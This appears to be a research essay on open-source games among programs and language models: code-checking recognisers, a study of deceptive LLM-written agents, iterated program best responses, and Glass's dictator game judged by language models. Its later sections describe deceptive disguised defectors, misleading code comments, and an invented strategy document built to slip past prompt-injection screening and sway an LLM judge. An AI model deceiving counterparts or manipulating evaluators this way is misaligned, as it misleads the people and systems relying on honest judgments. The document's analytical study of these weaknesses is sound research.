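The recogniser finds two instances of "cooperate" and no "defect", so it cooperates in every round while its opponent defects. Over 20 rounds, the opponent scores 100 points and the recogniser scores 0.

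The recogniser also fails with undisguised programs. Its own code contains each word once, in the line that counts them, so the counts tie and it defects against a copy of itself. It also defects against a plain Tit-for-Tat that contains neither word. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes both problems, but then the recogniser cooperates with a plain program that always defects. Counting only return values would not help much either, because a defector could include several `return "C"` lines that never run.

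A better recogniser checks what the opponent does. If the game software allows it, a program can run the opponent's function before choosing a move:

```python
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    sample = "def strategy_function(a, b, c, d): return 'C'"
    env = {"random": random, "math": math, "re": re}
    exec(opponent_program_code, env)
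    return env["strategy_function"](opp_history, my_history,
                                    opponent_program_code, sample)
```

This version runs the opponent's code with the current history and copies the resulting move. In this test run, it replaces its own code with a short sample program that always cooperates, and the opponent sees only the sample. When two copies meet, each runs the other, which runs the sample and gets "C", so both cooperate. The defector with the misleading variable name no longer gets cooperation, because it returns "D" in the test.

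But the sample creates a new weakness. A defector can consist of this one line:

```python
    return "C" if len(opponent_program_code) < 100 else "D"
```

The sample is 45 characters long, so the defector cooperates in the test. The recogniser's real code is much longer, so the defector defects in the actual game. The table shows what each recogniser does in the first round.

| Opponent | Keyword count with `>` | Keyword count with `>=` | Test run |
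|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the recogniser | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Plain Tit-for-Tat | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Plain constant defector | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Defector with the misleading name | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Defector that detects the sample | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

A useful partner can also fail the test. A program like PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, so it would fail a test that uses one as the sample opponent, even if it would cooperate with a conditional cooperator.

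Showing the opponent the recogniser's real code would avoid both problems, but two copies of the recogniser would then run each other forever. Grounded FairBot avoids this endless loop but sometimes cooperates with a defector.

In a repeated game, the recogniser could also watch the opponent's moves. If it defected after every defection, a disguised defector would earn 24 points over 20 rounds instead of 100, less than the 60 it would earn from steady cooperation. This safeguard doesn't work in a one-shot game, because there is no later round in which to retaliate.

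### A deceptive program that looks one move ahead

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive agent's full program and the plan behind it. The program comes from the ninth of ten meta-rounds in a Coin Game run (seed 5), in which the deceptive agent played blue against a payoff-maximizing agent playing red.

The plan starts from red's previous program, which was greedy and completely predictable. According to the plan, it headed for the red coin unless the blue coin was at least two steps closer, with an exception for defending a threatened red coin. Both players move at the same time, so blue can't wait to see where red goes, but it can use red's rule to predict the move. The plan has four steps:

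1. List every move blue could make.
2. For each one, predict red's move with the greedy rule.
3. Score the result as blue's points minus red's points.
4. Make the move with the highest score.

The printed program goes through these steps, but the prediction has no effect on its choice. The function that predicts red's target receives blue's possible new position but never uses it, so it predicts the same red move every time. The program then scores the two players' coins separately, which means that red's predicted move raises or lowers every option by the same amount:

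| Blue's move | Score if red is predicted to take no coin | Score if red is predicted to take the blue coin |
|---|---|---|
| Onto the red coin | 2 | 0 |
| Onto the blue coin | 1 | −1 |
| Onto neither | 0 | −2 |

In both columns, the program takes the red coin if it can reach it in one move, and otherwise the blue coin if it can reach that. If it can reach neither, it makes the first move on its list, even if that brings it no closer to a coin. A much shorter program with no look-ahead could play exactly the same way.

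The prediction also contains a mistake. To model red's side, the code swaps the players' positions but not their coins, so it treats the blue coin as red's own. The mistake is harmless only because the prediction doesn't affect the move. The preference for the red coin is also odd, because the agent's objective was to maximise its own score and either coin earns blue 1 point. The only difference is that the opponent loses 2 points when blue takes the red coin.

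The missing decoy function, `naive_greedy_move`, was supposed to look like a simple greedy rule while another function, `optimal_move`, made the real decision. In the printed program, the loop that evaluates each move is instead unhidden at the end. The program keeps some bland names from the plan, such as `score_after`, and some helper functions modelled on the opponent's. Even a perfect disguise could have influenced only one more program, because only one meta-round remained.

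The example suggests one reason why deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. Their code may fail to carry out a clever plan. But this is only one program, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chose because it was interesting, and they don't give the score of that match.

The payoffs also don't show that opponents detected the deception. Deceptive agents may have tried it only occasionally, or their opponents may have used defences that work without detecting it. Tit-for-Tat, for example, defects after its opponent defects, however innocent the opponent's code looks. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could show opponents the same deceptive program with and without its disguise and compare the programs they write in response.

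### How each check fails

The main ways of checking an opponent's code fail in different ways, even when the code on display is the code that runs.

| Check | Cooperators it may refuse | Defectors it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Any whose code differs | None |
| Text similarity | Those without the features it looks for | Those that copy these features |
| Grounded simulation | Those that take too long to run | Those that detect the simulation, and occasionally any defector |
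| Proof search | Those whose cooperation it can't prove within its limit | None, if its axioms prove only truths |

Exact match and proof search are safe against disguised defectors, but they can reject many cooperators when players write their programs independently. Text similarity is easier to implement than proof search and more flexible than exact match. But it can accept a defector or reject a cooperator, because it doesn't establish what the opponent will do.

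With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program loses 2 points by refusing a conditional cooperator that defects in return, but only 1 by accepting a defector. Over single rounds against 80 conditional cooperators and 20 defectors, a program that refuses everyone earns 100 points, one that accepts everyone earns 240, and one that makes no mistakes earns 260.

Accepting everyone seems to lose few points in this example only because the number of defectors is fixed. If a check accepts a disguised defector with probability s, the defector earns 1 + 4s points on average, which is more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation whenever s is above 1/2. In a repeated open-source game, the opponent's language model can study the check and design a disguise to pass it before the next meta-round. A realistic test would therefore let the defector's author read the check first, since a fixed set of defectors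 could make a weak check look safe.

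## What changes when a language model interprets the opponent's strategy directly?

The programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's matches can apply only tests that somebody wrote in advance. A language model can read unfamiliar code or ordinary English and judge what it means, so the players don't have to agree beforehand on a text or a programming style. Two recent designs use a model this way. In Programmatic Iterated Best Response, a model reads the opponent's program before the match and writes a program in response. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player's strategy is a short document in English, and a model reads both documents each time a player chooses a move.

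### Writing a program in reply to another

Yue Lin and colleagues propose Programmatic Iterated Best Response in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Players controlled by neural networks can't usefully read each other, because a network's behaviour depends on up to billions of numbers, and very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues therefore have a language model write each player's strategy as Python code, which a model can also read. They use o4-mini, the model with the highest scores on SPARC.

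The method works as follows:

1. Both players start with an initial program.
2. One player's program stays fixed. The model receives its code and a description of the game, and writes a new program for the other player.
3. The software runs the new program. If it crashes or fails a test, the error message becomes feedback.
4. The new program plays several episodes against the fixed one. The record of moves and payoffs becomes feedback too.
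5. A tool called TextGrad uses the feedback to revise the model's instructions, and the model writes the program again. Steps 3 to 5 repeat a set number of times.
6. The algorithm records the two programs' combined payoff, and the players swap roles.
7. After a set number of swaps, the algorithm returns the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff on record.

The finished programs do not receive each other's code. All reading happens between rounds, so if an opponent changed its program after the last rewrite, the other program would carry on as before. Lin and colleagues describe the method as a practical form of program equilibrium, but it lacks the run-time response that deters a player from switching to defection.

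### Results when interests align

Lin and colleagues test the method on three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the simplest, each player scores 1, 2 or 3 points if both choose the same action, depending on the action, and nothing if they choose differently. The programs immediately settled on the action worth 3. In the Penalty Game, two outcomes give each player 10 points, but both players lose points if they aim for different ones. The programs converged on one of the 10-point outcomes after a single update.

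The Climbing Game is harder. The table shows what each player earns:

| | Column player chooses 0 | Column player chooses 1 | Column player chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player chooses 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row player chooses 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11 each, but aiming for it is risky. A row player who thinks the column player's three actions are equally likely expects −6.3 from action 0, −7.7 from action 1 and 3.7 from action 2. The column player has a similar problem, so two cautious players both choose action 2 and earn 5 each.

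Reading the opponent's code doesn't necessarily get the players from there to a payoff of 11. If the row player sticks to action 2, the column player's best response is to switch to action 1, for a payoff of 6. The row player then also switches to action 1, for a payoff of 7. They stop there because neither can gain by changing alone. To reach 11, one of them has to choose action 0 even though it isn't a best response to the other's current action.

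Even so, the programs immediately reached 11 each. The model probably identified 11 as the best outcome from the payoffs and wrote a program that always aims for it. Two models given the payoffs but not each other's code might have done the same, but Lin and colleagues report no comparison with the code hidden.

The printed programs contain comments for the other model to read. One reads, "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." The other model can safely believe such a comment in this game, because the model that wrote it has nothing to gain by lying.

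The last test is Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents move around a five-by-five grid and collect food. In the usual version, an agent can collect some of the food alone, so the agents may compete for it. Lin and colleagues remove this competition by requiring both agents to load each item at the same time. They also adjust the payoffs to favour fast collection.

Some individual episodes came close to the best known combined payoff of about 0.554, but the average varied a lot from one update to the next and fell in the later stages. Some updates produced no result because the code crashed. The algorithm returned the programs from the 16th update, which had the highest average. The highest of many noisy averages is usually partly luck, so those programs would probably score lower in new episodes.

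### The same method in a Prisoner's Dilemma

No player in these games has any reason to exploit the other. Lin and colleagues justify open exchange of programs only for fully cooperative games and for zero-sum games that a system plays against itself to find an equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma is neither, and although they explain in an appendix how FairBot sustains cooperation in it, they run no experiment on it.

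It is easy to work out what the method would do in a single round with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose both initial programs always cooperate and the model finds the best reply each time:

| Update | Player 1 | Player 2 | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cooperates | Cooperates | Not recorded |
| Player 1 rewrites | Defects | Cooperates | 5 |
| Player 2 rewrites | Defects | Defects | 2 |

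Further updates change nothing. The algorithm then returns the pair with a combined payoff of 5, in which player 1 exploits player 2. This pair isn't an equilibrium, since player 2 would gain a point by defecting. In the three games where Lin and colleagues gave both players the same payoff, the pair with the highest combined payoff is always an equilibrium, because neither player can improve on the maximum.

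A real model might not follow the payoffs this closely. It could cooperate by default or because of its prompt. But the feedback in step 4 rewards a player's own payoff, so each revision would push the model towards defection unless the programs could also read each other at run time.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a similar loop for games in which individual and group interests conflict. A model writes a policy in Python, software checks and runs it, and the model revises it using the results. But every agent runs the same program. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a deterministic program always make the same move. Each earns 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so cooperation is the better choice and neither copy can exploit the other.

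### A game of written strategies

The Open-Strategy Dictator Game does include temptation. Glass adapts it from the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. Here the dictator can either share 60 units equally or take them all. A dictator's strategy is a document that may make the decision depend on the recipient's document.

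A language model judges each decision. It receives the rules and both documents, and is told to follow only the dictator's. It reasons about what that strategy implies, then answers "share" or "take". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged the main tournament.

Glass converts an amount v into a payoff of ln(1 + v), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A player who receives 30 units gets a payoff of ln 31, or about 3.43. Receiving all 60 gives ln 61, or about 4.11, and receiving nothing gives 0.

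Each pair of strategies plays twice, once with each as dictator. Over the two rounds, a strategy's payoff is:

| | Other strategy shares | Other strategy takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 3.43 + 3.43 = 6.87 | 3.43 + 0 = 3.43 |
| **Takes** | 4.11 + 3.43 = 7.54 | 4.11 + 0 = 4.11 |

(Glass rounds the highest payoff to 7.55.) Taking earns 0.68 more than sharing, whatever the other strategy does, but both strategies earn more if both share than if both take. The two rounds together are therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma.

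The logarithm creates the dilemma. If payoffs were simply amounts, two strategies that both shared would each get 30 + 30 = 60, the same as two that both took, so sharing would have no advantage.

The temptation to take is also fairly weak. If the other strategy shares with probability s, a strategy that always takes earns 4.11 + 3.43s, which is more than the 6.87 from mutual sharing only if s is above 80%. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 50%. A judge in this game can therefore miss many more defectors before always taking earns more than mutual sharing.

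### Nine strategies and their scores

Each of the nine strategies in Glass's main tournament plays the other eight and a copy of itself. The table shows how many strategies each one shares with and how many share with it.

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Shares with | Receives from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation Coalition | Take from selfish strategies and from any that are generous to them | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
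| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional Cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate and withhold from those that don't | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
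| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's decisions depend in a non-trivial way on the other's strategy | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

The two counts determine the score. A strategy starts with 9 × 4.11 for its nine decisions as dictator, loses 0.68 each time it shares, and gains 3.43 each time another strategy shares with it. The gain from being shared with once therefore offsets the loss from sharing five times. Selfish finishes last because only Generous shares with it, and avoiding the 0.68 loss on every decision doesn't make up for that.

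The judge handled differently worded documents well. The eight strategies other than Selfish shared in 54 of the 64 decisions among themselves, and seven of the eight took from Selfish. CliqueBot, which requires identical code, would have rejected every opponent except a copy of itself.

Mirror is also in equilibrium with itself, at least among these nine strategies. Against Mirror, Selfish earns 4.11 and every other strategy, including Mirror, earns 6.87, so neither of two players using Mirror could gain by switching. Generous is not in equilibrium with itself, because Cooperation Coalition takes from it and earns 7.54.

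Cooperation Coalition came within 0.05 points of winning by sharing with only three strategies, including itself, and taking from four that share with it, which are most of the rest. Its high rank complicates Glass's conclusion that conditional cooperation does best.

Two strategies can also fail to cooperate when the judge interprets both correctly. Cooperation Coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports Selfish. Chivalry treats this as an attack on an innocent player and takes from Cooperation Coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return. Both strategies oppose selfishness, but they earn 4.11 against each other instead of 6.87 because they treat Generous differently.

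### Which strategies spread?

A score against all nine strategies can be misleading if some of them would soon disappear. Glass therefore models a population in which successful strategies become more common. If R is a strategy's average payoff against the current population, its share of the next one is proportional to e^(βR), where β controls how strongly payoff matters. At β = 20, a strategy that earns 0.15 more than another becomes about 20 times as common as the other, because e^(20 × 0.15) is about 20. The calculation repeats until the shares stop changing.

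| β | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | All nine survive in appreciable numbers, from Mirror at 20% to Selfish at 1.6% |
| 5 | Mirror 37%, Cooperation Coalition 31%, Conditional Cooperator 30% |
| 20, most starts | Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and Conditional Cooperator at one third each |
| 20, other starts | Mirror 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous at 17% each |

At β = 20, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations reached the first of the two outcomes, in which Generous dies out. The other 20% ended with Chivalry protecting Generous, which usually requires Chivalry's initial share to exceed about 10% plus 1.3 times the initial share of Cooperation Coalition. In both outcomes, nearly every decision is to share, and total payoffs differ by only 0.3%.

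Selfish always shrinks to almost nothing, but the population model makes this more likely because every strategy keeps at least a tiny share. A population of only Selfish can therefore never be a stable result, even though it is an equilibrium in the underlying game, as in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma. A conditional strategy that also takes from Selfish loses nothing, and it gains an advantage as soon as it meets another cooperator, which the permanent small shares guarantee will happen.

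Glass also varies the payoffs. If a share is worth less than half the whole sum, players get less from mutual sharing than from mutual taking, and Selfish takes over. If a share is worth slightly more than half, Selfish nearly disappears. A share is worth at least half under any payoff function with diminishing returns, so the result depends on players valuing each extra unit less than the last. Chivalry's outcome requires higher stakes, and with logarithmic payoffs it is stable only when the sum to be divided exceeds about 26 units.

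Generous is a poor choice even for an author who cares only about everyone's total payoff. Glass assigns one strategy to all such authors, lets the self-interested authors adjust theirs, and compares the totals. Generous ranks eighth of nine whether these authors make up 5% or 50% of the population, because strategies that exploit it become more common. Cooperation Coalition, Chivalry and Mirror produce the highest totals, which are almost identical.

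No language model chooses or revises a strategy here. The population model changes how common the nine fixed documents are, using decisions the judge has already made. The results therefore depend on the judge and on the pool of documents, seven of which make sharing conditional. They don't show whether a model trying to win would submit something like Mirror or try to write a document that exploits it. Glass acknowledges that no strategy is best against every possible opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that recognises the strategy and treats it differently.

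### Would another judge agree?

To check how much the results depend on the judge, Glass had two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, decide all 81 cases.

| Comparison | Decisions that agree | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the main tournament | 79 of 81 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and the main tournament | 78 of 81 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | 76 of 81 | 6.2% |

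Many of the 81 decisions are very easy. Generous always shares and Selfish always takes, which settles 18 cases. In another seven, a conditional strategy faces a document that reads "I always TAKE." The two new judges disagree in five of the other 56 cases, or about 9%.

Glass describes all five disputed cases as borderline. They concern whether Conditional Cooperator should share with Intelligence, whether Cooperation Coalition should punish Anti-exploiter and Universalizability, and how Chivalry and Conditional Cooperator should treat each other. In each case, two of the three judges agree with the published decision. Changing a single one of these decisions can still change the ranking considerably:

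| Changed decision | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Chivalry shares with Conditional Cooperator | Conditional Cooperator rises from fourth to first, with 59.73 |
| Cooperation Coalition shares with Anti-exploiter | Anti-exploiter ties with Mirror for first |
| Cooperation Coalition shares with Universalizability | Universalizability ties with Mirror for first |
| Conditional Cooperator takes from Chivalry | Chivalry falls from third to sixth, with 54.22 |
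| Conditional Cooperator takes from Intelligence | None |

Generous and Selfish stay in the last two places in every row, so the finding that unconditional strategies do badly is much more secure than Mirror's first place. The large jumps occur because the two kinds of error have unequal effects. A strategy loses 3.43 points if the judge wrongly decides that another strategy should take from it, but only 0.68 if the judge wrongly makes it share. It therefore matters more that a document is easy to interpret than that its judgments of others are perfect.

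At least one disputed decision looks like a plain mistake. Chivalry does to the recipient what the recipient would do to someone who always shares. All three judges decided that Conditional Cooperator takes from Generous, which always shares, so Chivalry should take from Conditional Cooperator. A judge that decided otherwise contradicted its earlier answer.

The comparison has other limits. Two of the three judges are Anthropic models and may interpret documents in similar ways. Anthropic's safety filters also blocked Claude Fable 5 in eight cases involving Chivalry's harmless document, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided those instead. The three judges need 243 decisions to cover every case once, and the released data contain 281. The extra 38 are too few for any judge to have repeated the whole tournament, so it is unclear how often a judge would decide the same case differently.

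### Two consistent answers

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each shares only if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the rule. Following the rule step by step never produces an answer, because each copy's choice depends on the other's. FairBot has the same circularity. Proof search resolves it through Löb's theorem, and grounded simulation resolves it by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability, but Mirror's document includes neither method.

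The printed example shows how the judge chose sharing, with Mirror as the dictator and Universalizability as the recipient. Mirror's rule depends on whether Universalizability would share with Mirror, which in turn depends on whether a population of Mirrors would share with each other. The judge identifies the circularity, compares Mirror to Tit-for-Tat, and concludes that sharing is the natural answer because the strategy is "cooperative in nature".

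Glass agrees that this answer isn't logically required, but defends it as what Mirror's author most likely intended. This is a sensible way to read an ambiguous document, but it means the judge supplies part of the strategy. Glass calls the choice "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy".

Mirror's victory depends on that choice. If the judge had resolved the circle the other way, Mirror would have taken from its copy, and Mirror and Universalizability would have taken from each other. With every other decision unchanged, Mirror would have scored 53.54 and fallen from first to fifth.

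Glass suggests that Universalizability avoids the problem because its condition concerns a population of copies rather than its own treatment. This works against many opponents, but the circularity returns when it plays against itself, since it shares with its copy only if its copies share with each other. A simpler fix would be to add a sentence to the document telling the judge to share whenever both answers are consistent. Cooperation would then depend less on which model is judging.

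### Text written to sway the judge

Entrants can also write a document to influence the judge instead of describing a strategy. When Glass announced the game online in November 2025, a commenter predicted that the most successful entries would be texts that make the judge favour them whatever the opponent's strategy is. Glass replied that he reviews entries by hand and rejects clear attempts at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in text it is supposed to interpret. The rules also forbid secret passwords between entries. These rules are reasonable for a tournament, but they mean that it doesn't test how well the judge resists manipulation.

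False comments can lead models to misread code. *CodeCrash* (2025) added such comments to short programs and asked models to predict the output. One function combined three inputs into a dictionary (a table of labelled values), but the comments said that the inputs had no effect and that the function always returned an empty dictionary. OpenAI's GPT-4o worked through the code step by step and reached the correct result, but then gave the answer from the comments without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

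In an open-source game, a defector could use the same trick by adding a comment that its program always cooperates. The comment might mislead a model that read the code, though it would not affect a program that ran it. GPT-4o is much older than the judges in the dictator game. Newer models may be harder to fool, but Glass does not test them on misleading documents.

Studies of models as graders have found similar results. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording led all 14 models it tested to inflate their scores for wrong mathematics solutions. Screening out obvious manipulation might not be enough, since *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion in tasks that combine images and text.

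Here is an invented document that would pass a search for prompt injection:

> I believe in kindness and cooperation. I SHARE with every recipient that has earned my trust. A recipient earns my trust if its document has at least 10,000 words. Otherwise I TAKE.

The nine documents in the tournament total roughly 500 words, so this strategy would always take. A careful judge would notice this, but Anti-exploiter's rule depends on whether a strategy could be described as kind, cooperative or generous. A judge that gave too much weight to this strategy's opening sentences might decide that it fits.

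If this document replaced Selfish, seven of the other eight strategies would have to share with it for it to finish first, with about 61 points. With six, it would get 57.6 and lose to Mirror. A single model applies all eight strategies, so wording that misleads it about the document once may mislead it nearly every time. That could make seven shares much easier to get than if eight independent judges made the decisions.
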